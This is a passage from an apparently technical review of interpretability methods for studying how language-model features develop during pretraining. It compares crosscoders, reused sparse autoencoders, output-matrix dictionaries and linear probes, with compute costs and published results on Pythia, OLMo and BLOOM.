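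A shared dictionary can save a lot of compute on labelling, because each feature needs one description instead of one per checkpoint. With the 8-billion-parameter labelling model assumed earlier, describing 98,304 features once instead of 32 times saves about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is more than it took to train the crosscoder. Researchers who want every feature labelled at every checkpoint would therefore use less compute in total with a crosscoder than with separate SAEs. Those who label a sample of 100 features, as Ge and colleagues did, would save almost nothing.

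These comparisons hold the dictionary size constant, but Lindsey and colleagues compared quality, using a crosscoder that covered the 18 layers of one model. At large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as many training FLOP as separate SAEs to reach the same loss. With the same total number of features, it did much better, because it could represent a feature that persisted through many layers once instead of separately in each layer. Checkpoints may behave differently from layers, and none of the researchers named here has repeated the measurement on them.

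Lindsey and colleagues also tried designs meant to use less compute. Restricting each feature to a window of neighbouring layers worked no better than using a smaller full crosscoder with the same FLOP. In a more promising design, each feature's encoder reads a single layer and its decoders write to that layer and all later ones. This design needed fewer FLOP than a full crosscoder to reach the same loss, but three to four times as many features. They think it might take less compute than separate SAEs if the decoders computed only the active features.

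With 32 checkpoints, using a single encoder per feature would cut the encoder FLOP by a factor of 32 for a given number of features. Even with four times as many features, the encoders would use an eighth as many FLOP. The saving would matter most for small models with wide dictionaries, because about 90% of the FLOP for the Pythia-6.9B crosscoder go to harvesting, which this design does not reduce.

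### Reading a feature's history from its decoder norms

All the checkpoints share the code, so any difference in a feature's strength between checkpoints has to appear in the decoder vectors. With the simplest penalty, where Ω leaves its input unchanged, a decoder vector's norm closely follows the feature's strength at that checkpoint.

Suppose the code for a feature is f on some token, and that the activation at one checkpoint really contains a vector of length f × m in the feature's direction. Here m is the feature's true strength at that checkpoint. If no other feature overlaps with it, training chooses the decoder norm n that makes this as small as possible:

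- (f × m − f × n)² + λ × f × n

The answer is n = m − λ/(2f), or zero if that is negative. With f = 2 and λ = 0.4, the norm is 0.1 below the true strength. Ge and colleagues instead use tanh as Ω, which rises almost in proportion to small inputs and levels off at 1 for large ones. They also penalize features that are active very often. The last column below applies tanh to the same example without that penalty or the threshold.

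| True strength m | Norm with the simple penalty | Norm with tanh |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Either way, the norm rises and falls with the feature's strength, so researchers can plot it over training to show the feature's history. Both penalties also erase the weakest feature.

Decoder norms are comparable only within one feature. Doubling all of a feature's decoder vectors and halving its code changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty, so a feature with a norm of 0.9 isn't necessarily stronger than another with 0.3. He and colleagues note that the same rescaling is possible in their crosscoder for output weights. Ge and colleagues rescale each feature's norms to a maximum of 1 before plotting them.

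Comparing checkpoints also requires activations of similar size, so Ge and colleagues scale every checkpoint's activations to the same average length. This can distort the curves of feature norms. In Stanford CRFM's GPT-2 model, the vectors that mark each token's position start out larger than the word vectors and make up most of the activation's length. Scaling then makes everything else look small, so features already present at step 0 seem to strengthen later. A feature's norm may therefore rise because something else in the activation has shrunk.

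Ge and colleagues tested the decoder norms against linear probes. They used a small, 6,144-feature crosscoder on Pythia-160M. For each feature, they trained a probe at every checkpoint to predict, from that checkpoint's activation alone, whether the feature was active. If the norm measures how strongly a checkpoint represents a feature, the probe should make fewer errors where the norm is high. The correlation between probe error and decoder norm averaged −0.867 across features, with a standard deviation of 0.153.

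That is good evidence that a feature with a low norm is usually hard to read from the activations. It is less informative about whether the model uses the feature, because the labels come from the crosscoder. The spread also means the relationship is noticeably weaker for some features. The test used the smallest dictionary, while the main results come from one sixteen times as large.

### What the curves show in Pythia

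Ge and colleagues first checked that sharing a dictionary did not make reconstruction worse. They compared the crosscoder with separate SAEs, one trained on each checkpoint with the same settings and number of features. The crosscoder's explained variance and L0 were similar to the SAEs' at every checkpoint, even though each SAE only had to fit one. On the final checkpoint, the crosscoder had a slightly better trade-off between the two. A likely reason is that its encoder takes in the same token's activations from all 32 checkpoints, which gives it more evidence about which features should be active.

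Most features followed one of two patterns. Initialisation features existed in the random network at step 0. Their norms dropped suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then declined gradually for the rest of training. The norms of emergent features stayed close to zero until about step 1,000 and peaked at very different times after that. Some emergent features formed abruptly and others gradually. In the first two layers of Pythia-160M, most features were initialisation features, which is consistent with Xu and colleagues finding token-level features at step 0.

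Once formed, most emergent features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. This is close to the maximum of 66% for a feature that formed at step 1,000, since only 21 of the 32 checkpoints are from that step or later. Ge and colleagues counted a feature as present where its norm was above 0.3. The scale of the norms is arbitrary, so that cutoff could be stricter for some features than for others.

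In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the preceding token formed around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Induction features, which activate when a token repeats and help predict the token that followed it earlier, mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as did features that respond to a particular context. This order is plausible because induction depends on information about preceding tokens.

#### The turn near step 1,000

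Ge and colleagues compared each feature's decoder vectors at every pair of checkpoints. The directions changed sharply about when the emergent features began to form, and vectors from before step 1,000 were nearly at right angles to those from after it. The directions then rotated slowly, and at the end of training they were still clearly similar to what they had been just after the sharp change.

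The result needs some care because the published comparison covers emergent features, which had very small norms before step 1,000. The direction of a vector close to zero is weak evidence of what the model represents. Initialisation features have substantial norms before and after the turn, so they would be a better test of whether established features change direction.

Ge and colleagues have independent evidence that something changes in this period. They compared the model's predictions with the frequencies of single tokens and of pairs of tokens in 10 million tokens of text. The predictions matched both early in training, and the training loss approached the lowest value that a model could reach with those frequencies alone. They suggest that the model first fits these statistics and only then forms the sparse features that reduce the loss further.

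They also measured how much of the activation space the features occupy, using a dimensionality for each feature:

- dimensionality of feature i = ‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (uᵢ · dⱼ)²

Here dᵢ is the feature's decoder vector at a checkpoint and uᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all the others scores 1, and two features with identical vectors each score one half. The total over all features fell and then rose around the turn. In the largest crosscoder on Pythia-160M, it ended at about 70% of the 768 available dimensions. Ge and colleagues interpret this as the model compressing its initial features to make room for new ones.

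Repeating the analysis on two other Pythia-160M runs with different random seeds gave the same two patterns and turning point, as did training the crosscoder on another collection of text. The GPT-2 model also showed two phases with a transition near step 1,000, despite the distortion described above. These repeats support the general trends, but they don't show whether a particular feature would reappear if researchers retrained the crosscoder on the same checkpoints from another seed. Features often don't reappear when separate SAEs are retrained this way.

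Some of the features also affect what the model predicts. Ge and colleagues ranked features by their estimated effect on subject-verb agreement, as in "The teachers near the desk are". Removing a few dozen of the top features broke performance at checkpoints throughout training, and keeping only a few dozen restored it. Features for plural nouns appeared before features for the phrase between subject and verb, and three features were each the largest contributor at different times. On a task where the model has to work out who receives an object, removing the top features harmed performance, but keeping only those features didn't restore it.

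### Pairs and triplets of checkpoints

A crosscoder over two or three checkpoints is much smaller, and a single GPU can train it. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on billion-parameter versions of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM. Training on a pair of checkpoints took about 6 hours on one A100, and training on a triplet took about 12. If each further checkpoint added another 6 hours, 32 checkpoints would take nearly eight days.

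With so few checkpoints, it matters a lot which ones are included. Bayazit and colleagues picked checkpoints where the model's grammar or its activations changed quickly, and always included one from the end of training.

They wanted to know when a feature begins to matter for a task, which the decoder norm doesn't measure. A feature can be strong at a checkpoint and have no effect on the answer. Their tasks again test subject-verb agreement, with a text that the model can complete with a correct or an incorrect word. They define:

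- m = log p(incorrect word) − log p(correct word)
- indirect effect (IE) = m after setting the feature to zero − m before
- relative indirect effect at checkpoint 2 = |IE₂| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂|)

A positive IE means the feature was helping, since removing it makes the incorrect word more likely. The relative effect is 0 if the feature matters only at the first checkpoint, 1 if only at the second, and 0.5 if equally at both. With three checkpoints, each gets its share of the total. A feature in Pythia for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students", had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training.

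Removing 16,384 features one at a time would take too many runs, so Bayazit and colleagues estimate all the effects together from gradients at ten points between each feature's normal value and zero. Because the formula uses absolute values, a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another also scores 0.5, so the signs of its indirect effects must be checked before it can be called shared.

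To test the measure, they removed the ten most important features for each task and compared the damage at two checkpoints. The relative effect had an average rank correlation with the result of 0.945 in Pythia and 0.952 in OLMo, compared with 0.787 and 0.843 for the equivalent ratio of decoder norms. The decoder-norm ratio did worst on one task between 128 million and 1 billion tokens, at 0.316, so decoder norms were a poor guide to importance for that task at the earliest checkpoints. The test favours the relative effect, which estimates the same quantity they measured.

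Early in Pythia's training, the important features responded to word fragments such as "-ans" and "-ists", and later ones responded to grammatical classes, including prepositions and nouns formed from verbs. In BLOOM, features shared between languages replaced many that worked in only one, although Hindi and Arabic shared fewer. The researchers annotated the features themselves, without seeing the relative effects.

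#### Distant checkpoints share less

Bayazit and colleagues report more dead features (features that no validation text activates) when checkpoints are further apart in training. The table gives averages over three random seeds. Its last column is the rise in the model's prediction loss when the crosscoder's reconstruction replaces the real activation at the latest checkpoint.

| Model | Checkpoints, in training tokens | Dead features out of 16,384 | Rise in loss |
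|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 128 million, 1 billion | 9 | 0.07 |
| Pythia | 1 billion, 4 billion | 1 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 4 billion, 286 billion | 9 | 0.48 |
| Pythia | 1, 4 and 286 billion | 19 | 0.54 |
| OLMo | 2 billion, 4 billion | 0 | 0.20 |
| OLMo | 4 billion, 33 billion | 0 | 0.21 |
| OLMo | 33 billion, 3,048 billion | 425 | 0.35 |
| OLMo | 4, 33 and 3,048 billion | 101 | 0.43 |
| BLOOM | 550 million, 6 billion | 6 | 0.20 |
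| BLOOM | 6 billion, 55 billion | 8 | 0.29 |
| BLOOM | 55 billion, 341 billion | 12 | 0.18 |
| BLOOM | 6, 55 and 341 billion | 19 | 0.22 |

The rise in dead features comes almost entirely from the OLMo checkpoint at 3,048 billion tokens, where 425 features are dead, only 2.6% of the dictionary. Pythia's last pair of checkpoints has 9 dead features, although the token count grows 72-fold between them, nearly as much as OLMo's 92-fold. Some of the features counted as dead may just be rare, because the validation text is only about 120,000 tokens long.

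The last column is more consistent. In all three models, adding a third checkpoint to a pair made the reconstruction of the latest checkpoint worse when the dictionary stayed at 16,384 features. A crosscoder over many checkpoints probably needs a larger dictionary to do as well, and FLOP grow in proportion to dictionary size.

### When a low norm doesn't mean an absent feature

A crosscoder matches features across checkpoints as it learns its dictionary, so any matching mistakes become part of the dictionary. It could put two unrelated features under one index or spread one feature over several.

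Ge and colleagues argue that a crosscoder's training discourages it from merging different features under one index. If one index stood for an early feature about French and a late one about prices, French words would also activate it at the late checkpoints, which would add the price vector to activations where it doesn't belong and raise the reconstruction error. This argument is convincing for features that are active on different tokens, but less so when nearly all of one feature's tokens also activate the other. Xu and colleagues, for example, tracked a "firm" feature that narrowed to companies during training. A crosscoder feature for companies could have a sizeable norm at step 0 just because the random network gives "firm" its own vector. Its norm curve would then start thousands of steps before the model distinguished the two meanings of "firm".

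Splitting does happen in the largest crosscoder trained by Ge and colleagues, where three features all respond to long passages of repeated text. Each exists for one continuous stretch of training, and the stretches don't overlap. The features have similar directions, and Ge and colleagues treat them as one concept whose activation pattern shifted slightly during training. Someone who read the three curves separately could conclude that the model gained and lost three features. Ge and colleagues found that almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 had exactly one such feature, while the total number across the run grew with the size of the dictionary.

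They describe such cases as rare and mostly limited to features that are active very often. They expect few because splitting wastes space in the dictionary. However, the penalty doesn't prevent splitting, because it adds up a feature's contribution at each checkpoint, and the total is the same whether one feature covers 20 checkpoints or two features cover 10 each. Wasted space matters less as dictionaries grow, which fits the increase they saw.

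Comparisons between a base model and its chat version have a similar problem. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups by relative norm, with between four and five thousand specific to each model and the rest shared. Most model-specific features had no obvious interpretation. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports that crosscoders can mark features as specific to one model when both have them.

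The simple penalty can produce this error in two ways. First, it reduces a weak feature's norm to zero, as the table of strengths showed, so a concept that is strong in the chat model and weak in the base model appears to exist only in the chat model. Second, the penalty is no lower for one shared feature than for two separate features, one for each model, so it does little to favor the shared one.

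So a norm near zero at step 500 shows either that the feature was too weak to be worth its penalty or that another index covered it then. The step at which a curve starts to rise is therefore best read as the latest step by which the feature formed. The probe test of Ge and colleagues partly addresses this ambiguity, because a probe has no sparsity penalty and could still find a weak feature that the crosscoder had erased. The probes generally failed where the norms were low, which suggests that most of the absences are real.

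#### Changing the training or checking afterwards

Minder and colleagues use the BatchTopK design, which keeps a fixed number of active features in each batch. They rank features by the code multiplied by the sum of the feature's two decoder norms. A shared concept counts once towards the fixed number if a single feature represents it and twice if each model has its own, so training favours the shared feature. The design also doesn't penalise the size of selected features, so nothing pushes their weaker norm to zero.

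Over 32 checkpoints, the same ranking might favor long-lived features. A feature with a norm of 1 at two checkpoints would score 2 times its code, while one with that norm at every checkpoint would score 32 times its code. Short-lived features, which a study of training most needs to find, would often rank too low to be kept. This is a prediction from the formula, which Minder and colleagues applied only to a pair of models.

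A second fix is to reserve some features for each model in advance. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares a crosscoder built this way, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, with a standard one on pairs of unrelated models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Two models need only three groups of features, one for each model and one they share. Features that can start and stop at any of 32 checkpoints would need 528 groups, one for every possible stretch of consecutive checkpoints. Researchers would have to use a few broad periods instead, chosen before they knew when anything changed.

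Checking the finished crosscoder is easier. When a feature's norm falls to zero, a researcher can use the decoder weights alone to look for another feature with a similar decoder direction at the next checkpoint, as Ge and colleagues did with a cutoff of 0.7. To find features that the penalty erased, the researcher can keep the code fixed and refit each checkpoint's decoder without any penalty, which is an ordinary least-squares problem. If the norm at step 500 rises well above zero after refitting, the model had at least a trace of the feature by then. But the refit still depends on a code computed from all 32 checkpoints, so the trace could also come from an older feature that is active on many of the same tokens, as with "firm".

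## Can a dictionary be reused, or fitted to weights alone?

A crosscoder has to train on activations from every checkpoint it covers. Researchers can avoid most of that work by training one SAE on the final checkpoint and applying it unchanged to the earlier ones. They can also fit a dictionary directly to one of the model's weight matrices, which takes no text or model runs.

### Applying the final dictionary to earlier checkpoints

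A reused SAE still needs activations from each earlier checkpoint, but only enough to measure how active its features are. Training the 98,304-feature SAE on one layer of Pythia-160M takes about 9.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP for 800 million tokens, while running 10 million tokens through another checkpoint and the finished SAE takes about 6 × 10¹⁵. For 32 checkpoints, reusing one SAE takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in total, compared with 3.1 × 10¹⁹ for separate SAEs and 2.5 × 10¹⁸ for a warm-started series. Reuse also leaves only one dictionary to label.

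The drawback is that the final dictionary has no entry for a feature that the model formed early and later lost, because an SAE learns only what helps reconstruct its training activations. What the researcher then observes depends on the lost feature's direction. Suppose the final dictionary has only two features, with directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0).

- If the lost feature pointed along (0, 0, 1), an early activation of (2, 0, 1.5) becomes (2, 0, 0) after reconstruction. The missing third number is a visible error.
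- If the lost feature pointed along (0.6, 0.8, 0), an early activation of (1.2, 1.6, 0) activates both final features and the reconstruction is perfect. The researcher would conclude that two concepts were present when neither was.

The number of lost features may be large. According to *Features have life history. And we should care*, features in two Pythia models formed and died about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. From step 1,000 to the end of training in Pythia-160M, matching could follow 43% of the features with the most widely spread activity, but only 0.6% of those with the narrowest. These figures probably overstate the losses, because one failed match ends a feature's history. The SAEs also had little training, with only 256,000 activations each if each batch held 64 single activations.

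A reused SAE can also miss surviving features. The same study followed about 50 long-lived features in each model. By step 1,000 they were already active on much the same tokens as at the end, but their decoder directions had almost no similarity to the final ones. Putting the step-1,000 directions into the final dictionary raised Pythia-160M's prediction loss by 0.96 nats, slightly more than the 0.90 from removing the features entirely. The final directions probably fit activations at step 1,000 just as badly, so a reused SAE would date the appearance of these features too late.

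Training a second SAE on an early checkpoint and applying it to later ones would recover some of the lost features, but rotation would cause the same difficulty in that direction.

### Evidence from fine-tuned models

Most tests of reuse come from fine-tuning, where researchers want to apply a base model's SAE to its chat version. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a 2024 project for an AI safety course, tried reusing SAEs from Mistral-7B on a version fine-tuned on mathematics, and SAEs from Gemma 2B on a version fine-tuned on Python code.

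| | Mistral-7B, base | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Gemma 2B, base | Gemma 2B, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between base and fine-tuned activations | | 0.96 | | 0.67 |
| Explained variance | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.97 | −10.27 |
| L0 | 83 | 90 | 54 | 85 |
| Rise in loss from using the reconstruction | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 4.21 |

An explained variance of −10.27 means that the squared error was more than 11 times the variance of the activations, so replacing every activation with the average would have been far more accurate. The Python version had been fine-tuned twice, since it started from Gemma's chat model. In earlier tests, Gemma 2B SAEs had not worked on the chat model either.

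In the failed case, activation similarity between the two models averaged 0.39, compared with 0.96 for Mistral, but about 10% of the sampled features still scored above 0.8. Some features may therefore remain usable when the dictionary as a whole does not, though the project did not check what those features meant.

Later Gemma models gave better results. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that a base SAE on Gemma 2 2B raised the loss by 0.863 on the base model and 0.886 on the chat model. The SAE transferred, since the two increases are similar, but both are large. Lieberum and colleagues also found that base SAEs reconstruct chat activations well. They speculate that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses its old features, and adds a few chat features that matter little for predicting the next token. If so, explained variance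 would fall by more than the loss rises, as happened with Mistral.

Those few new features may be the ones a researcher is looking for. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares base SAEs for Gemma with copies trained further on chat data. The two had similar losses, but the chat SAEs reconstructed the direction associated with refusing a request more accurately, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 compared with 0.86 for the base SAEs. At a cosine of 0.86, about 26% of the direction's squared length is missing, compared with 4% at 0.98.

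Reuse is nevertheless common, even on very large models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) applies one SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, to several versions that were trained further.

These results support reusing a dictionary between late checkpoints, which differ by a modest amount of training. They give weaker support for applying an SAE trained on the final checkpoint to step 1,000 of Pythia, when 99% of training remains.

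One possible remedy is to translate the activations before applying the SAE. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models with Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved SAE weights between models of different sizes with an affine map, which multiplies an activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector. Starting a larger model's SAE from the translated weights could cut the compute needed to train that SAE by 50%. A map between two checkpoints of Pythia-160M would have about 590,000 weights, compared with 151 million in the SAE. It could undo a rotation of the whole activation space but could not add an entry for a feature missing from the SAE.

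### Checking the fit at each checkpoint

A feature's absence at an early checkpoint means little unless the SAE reconstructs that checkpoint's activations reasonably well. Three measurements together give a fair picture:

- **Explained variance**, calculated with that checkpoint's own mean and variance. The researcher should first scale the activations to the same average length at every checkpoint, since features with fixed thresholds would otherwise fall silent wherever activations are small.
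- **L0**, which tends to rise when several final features stand in for one that is missing, as in the toy case above.
- **The rise in loss** when the reconstruction replaces the real activation.

These numbers are easier to interpret next to the numbers for an SAE adapted to the same checkpoint. A researcher could warm-start three such SAEs from the final SAE. If a twentieth of the usual tokens is enough, training them would add about an eighth to the compute for reuse. Where the adapted SAE does much better, the reused one is missing something, so a feature's low activity in it is not evidence that the model lacked that feature. The comparison would also help explain the dip that Sawmya and colleagues found at step 30,000.

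Comparing activations directly takes even less compute. Collecting activations on 256,000 tokens from a checkpoint of Pythia-160M takes about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP, roughly 1/12,000 of what it takes to train the SAE. A low cosine similarity with the final activations is a good reason not to reuse the dictionary, but a high one is not enough to justify reuse. The Mistral SAE transferred well at a similarity of 0.96, but *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* reports experiments in which activations at least that similar produced quite different feature activity.

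### A dictionary for the output matrix

He and colleagues avoid activations with a method they call parameter-trajectory crosscoding. They apply it to the output matrix, the last set of weights in the model, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model scores each possible next token by multiplying the token's row w by the final activation h:

- score of token v = h · w_v

As training changes the rows, the scores change even for the same activation. The vocabulary stays fixed, so the row for "dog" at step 512 corresponds to the row for "dog" at step 143,000. These matched rows take the place of the matched activations that an ordinary crosscoder gets by running the same text through every checkpoint.

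The method has four steps:

1. **Normalise.** At each checkpoint, subtract the average row and divide by the typical size of the remaining entries. Otherwise a checkpoint with large weights would dominate the training.
2. **Encode.** For each token, multiply its row at each of the 32 checkpoints by that checkpoint's encoder, and add up the results. This gives one code per token, shared by all checkpoints.
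3. **Gate.** At each checkpoint, keep a feature only if its code multiplied by its decoder norm there exceeds a learned threshold.
4. **Decode.** Rebuild the token's row at each checkpoint from the features that remain, using that checkpoint's decoder.

The gate and the sparsity penalty come from Ge and colleagues. As a feature's decoder norm grows, the feature activates on more tokens, in the order of their codes, so the dictionary cannot represent two tokens swapping places in that order during training.

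A feature here is a group of tokens whose scores change together. When the final activation has a component along the feature's direction, the score of each of the feature's active tokens shifts in proportion to that token's code and the decoder norm.

He and colleagues fitted dictionaries to three Pythia models and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The fourth column below is the number of entries in the 32 matrices, calculated from their dimensions.

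| Model | Features | Weights in the dictionary | Entries in the 32 matrices | Explained variance | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 24,576 | 1.21 billion | 1.24 billion | 0.920 | 287 |
| Pythia-1B | 24,576 | 3.22 billion | 3.30 billion | 0.861 | 517 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32,768 | 8.59 billion | 6.61 billion | 0.808 | 742 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 32,768 | 8.59 billion | 13.2 billion | 0.853 | 558 |

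The dictionaries are about as large as the data they describe, and for Pythia-6.9B they are larger. As He and colleagues point out, the explained variance was also measured on the same rows the dictionaries were trained on. Explained variance is therefore a weak test of whether the features are real groupings, although the dictionaries for Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B mostly did almost as well on checkpoints left out of the fit.

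Weight dictionaries are also less sparse than most activation dictionaries. When He and colleagues raised the sparsity penalty on an 8,192-feature dictionary for Pythia-160M, L0 fell from about 160 to 23 and explained variance fell from 0.75 to 0.53. Ge and colleagues' activation crosscoders for the same model had an L0 of roughly 50. At that sparsity, the weight dictionary would explain far less variance than the 0.92 in the table.

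### Why fitting weights takes so little compute

The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so when He and colleagues went through all the rows 300 times, they used about 15 million training examples. Ge and colleagues trained on 800 million tokens of text. For Pythia-160M, the 32 output matrices take up about 2.5 GB at 16-bit precision, compared with 39 TB for the activations of one layer.

| 32 checkpoints | Output matrix, FLOP | Activation crosscoder of the same size, one layer, FLOP |
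|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, 24,576 features | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Pythia-6.9B, 32,768 features | 7.8 × 10¹⁷ | 3.9 × 10²⁰ |

These estimates use the formula from earlier, without harvesting for the output matrix. The method needs about 130 times less compute than an activation crosscoder on the small model and 500 times less on the large one, where harvesting makes up most of the crosscoder's total. Fitting the dictionary for Pythia-160M takes about 0.04% of the model's pretraining compute.

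He et al. report that fits on Pythia-160M took 4 to 8 hours on one to three A100-class GPUs. Fits on Pythia-6.9B and OLMo 2 each took the same time on four GPUs, or 16 to 32 GPU-hours. These times exclude extracting the matrices from the checkpoints. Bayazit et al. needed about 6 hours on one A100 for an activation crosscoder covering only two checkpoints of a billion-parameter model.

The method saves no memory during training. Its dictionary for Pythia-6.9B has as many weights as Ge and colleagues' crosscoder for that model, so it needs several GPUs.

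### Comparison with simpler dictionaries

He et al. trained an SAE on the output matrix of Pythia-160M's final checkpoint and applied it to the earlier checkpoints. It fitted the final matrix but not the early ones. This is the most direct evidence here that reuse fails across a whole pretraining run. The SAE was trained on weights, so one trained on activations might do better or worse.

They also trained 32 separate SAEs, one per checkpoint, with 8,192 features each. These explained 73% to 82% of the variance, similar to the 78% explained by a shared dictionary of the same width. However, the separate SAEs used 925 to 1,150 active features per row, more than the 768 entries in a row, while the shared dictionary used about 204. The 32 SAEs have 403 million weights in total, as many as the shared dictionary, so sharing improves sparsity and keeps the feature numbering consistent across checkpoints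 but doesn't reduce the number of weights.

The comparison may favor the shared dictionary, because He and colleagues trained the separate SAEs for 100 passes through the data instead of 300 and with a single penalty weight. A stronger penalty would have made the separate SAEs sparser, though with somewhat worse reconstruction.

Principal component analysis (PCA), which describes every row using the same full set of directions, would need roughly 1,360 to 1,660 components to match the Pythia-1B dictionary at a single checkpoint, compared with the dictionary's 517 or so active features per row.

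As with reused SAEs, a dictionary can explain much of the variance and still fit poorly. When He and colleagues replaced the output matrix with its reconstruction at the final checkpoint, the loss rose by 0.23 nats for Pythia-1B and 0.35 for Pythia-6.9B, and about 70% of the top predictions stayed the same. For the 8,192-feature dictionary on Pythia-160M, the loss rose by 3.76 nats, even though the dictionary explained 78% of the variance. The relative scores were mostly right, but their overall scale was wrong.

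### When the output matrix changes

To find the period of greatest change, He and colleagues measured six things between neighbouring checkpoints, including how much the decoder norms changed and how far the decoder directions rotated. They combined the six measures into one score that is high only when all of them are. For comparison, they shifted each measure in time separately, which preserves its shape but breaks any coincidence in timing with the others.

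In all three Pythia models, the score peaked between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. For the two smaller models, none of the 200 shifted versions scored as high, but about 4% did for Pythia-6.9B. OLMo 2 scored highest between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but 12% of shifted versions matched that score, so the result could be chance.

The timing is close to the turn that Ge and colleagues found near step 1,000 in the activations of a middle layer. The window's exact limits are less informative, because He and colleagues fixed its width in advance and it contains only two checkpoints, steps 512 and 1,000. The largest movement in the raw weights, measured without a dictionary, comes slightly earlier, between steps 128 and 512.

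The window hardly depends on the dictionary's settings. Twenty of the 21 Pythia dictionaries gave the same window, and the other gave the next one. The histories of individual features are much less stable. In the 8,192-feature dictionaries for Pythia-160M, the share of features classed as persistent rose from under 1% to 83% as the sparsity weight went from 0.3 to 1.8. A single feature's curve from one fit is therefore weak evidence of how that feature developed.

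The choice of checkpoints matters just as much. In the main Pythia-1B dictionary, 24% of features were strong early and then decayed. When He and colleagues fitted a dictionary only to checkpoints from step 256 onwards, the share fell to 0.02%. The model was the same, but the new dictionary's training did not reward learning features that mattered mainly before step 256. An SAE fitted only to the final checkpoint has the same problem more severely.

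### Limits of using the output matrix

The output matrix is about 24% of the weights in Pythia-160M and only 3% in Pythia-6.9B. A dictionary fitted to it describes how the model turns its final activation into scores, but not what the layers compute before that. The layers' computation and the conversion to scores can develop at different times. Using linear probes, He et al. found that the final activations contained information about subject number before the model's scores reflected it.

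They also trained four models of 31 million parameters, three of which differed only in the learning rate of the output matrix. Each fourfold increase in that rate made the typical feature peak one saved checkpoint earlier, from step 128 to 64 to 32, yet all four models' final losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. A date read from the output matrix may therefore reflect the developers' choice of learning rate more than when the model learned something.

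The rows can also change without changing the model's scores. The model normalises its final activation and multiplies each entry by a learned number before applying the output matrix. If training doubles one of those numbers and halves the matching column of the matrix, every score stays the same, but the rows and the dictionary change.

Fitting a dictionary to weights takes no text, but testing whether a feature matters does. He et al. ran step-1,000 activations of Pythia-1B through the reconstructed final matrix and tested subject-verb agreement. Removing eight features lowered accuracy from 90% to 49%, about chance, while accuracy was 93% after removing eight comparable random features. They found no such small group of features for a task where the model has to identify who receives an object.

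The method could extend to other matrices whose rows stay aligned across checkpoints, such as the input embedding table, which also has one row per token. Neurons keep their positions during training too, but Pythia-160M has only 3,072 per layer, which is few examples for fitting a dictionary of thousands of features. Neurons also have no readable names to help interpret the groups.

Most other dictionaries and decompositions fitted to weights describe a single finished model. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) fits a sparse dictionary to one model's output matrix to explain why particular tokens score highly. Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into components with separate functions, and would cover the layers that He and colleagues leave out. They note that it typically works on one state of a model and needs inputs as well as weights, so a study of many checkpoints would have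 to repeat it at each one and then match the components across checkpoints.

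## When are linear probes enough?

Researchers who know in advance which property they want to study can use a linear probe instead of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. To find out when Pythia's activations begin to distinguish singular from plural subjects, they can write labelled sentences, run them through each checkpoint and fit a probe to the activations. The labels mean the same thing at every checkpoint, so the results can be compared directly, without matching features. Refitting the probe at each checkpoint also lets it track a direction that rotates during training. The approach predates the use of sparse autoencoders on language models, and Liu and colleagues applied it to the earlier model RoBERTa in *Probing Across Time* (2021).

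### The price of 2,000 prompts

Running 2,000 labelled prompts of 100 tokens each through one checkpoint of Pythia-6.9B takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. This produces the activations of all 32 layers, and fitting a probe to each layer adds less than 0.1% to the compute, even with 1,000 passes over the data.

| Pythia-6.9B | Tokens per checkpoint | FLOP, one checkpoint | FLOP, 154 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
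| Probes, 2,000 prompts | 200,000 | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 4.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Probes, 1 million prompts | 100 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ | 2.1 × 10²⁰ |
| SAE with 32,768 features, one layer | 800 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 1.9 × 10²¹ |

Probing all 154 checkpoints with 2,000 prompts takes about 3.4% of the compute for one SAE at one checkpoint. A GPU sustaining 100 trillion FLOP per second would finish the probing in about 71 minutes, while downloading the 2.1 TB of weights over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take more than four hours.

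Probing studies can cover many checkpoints on little hardware. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) probed 37 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and 20 of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 in about six hours on one laptop. Qian and colleagues (2024), whom Reblitz-Richardson cites, covered 360 checkpoints of Amber.

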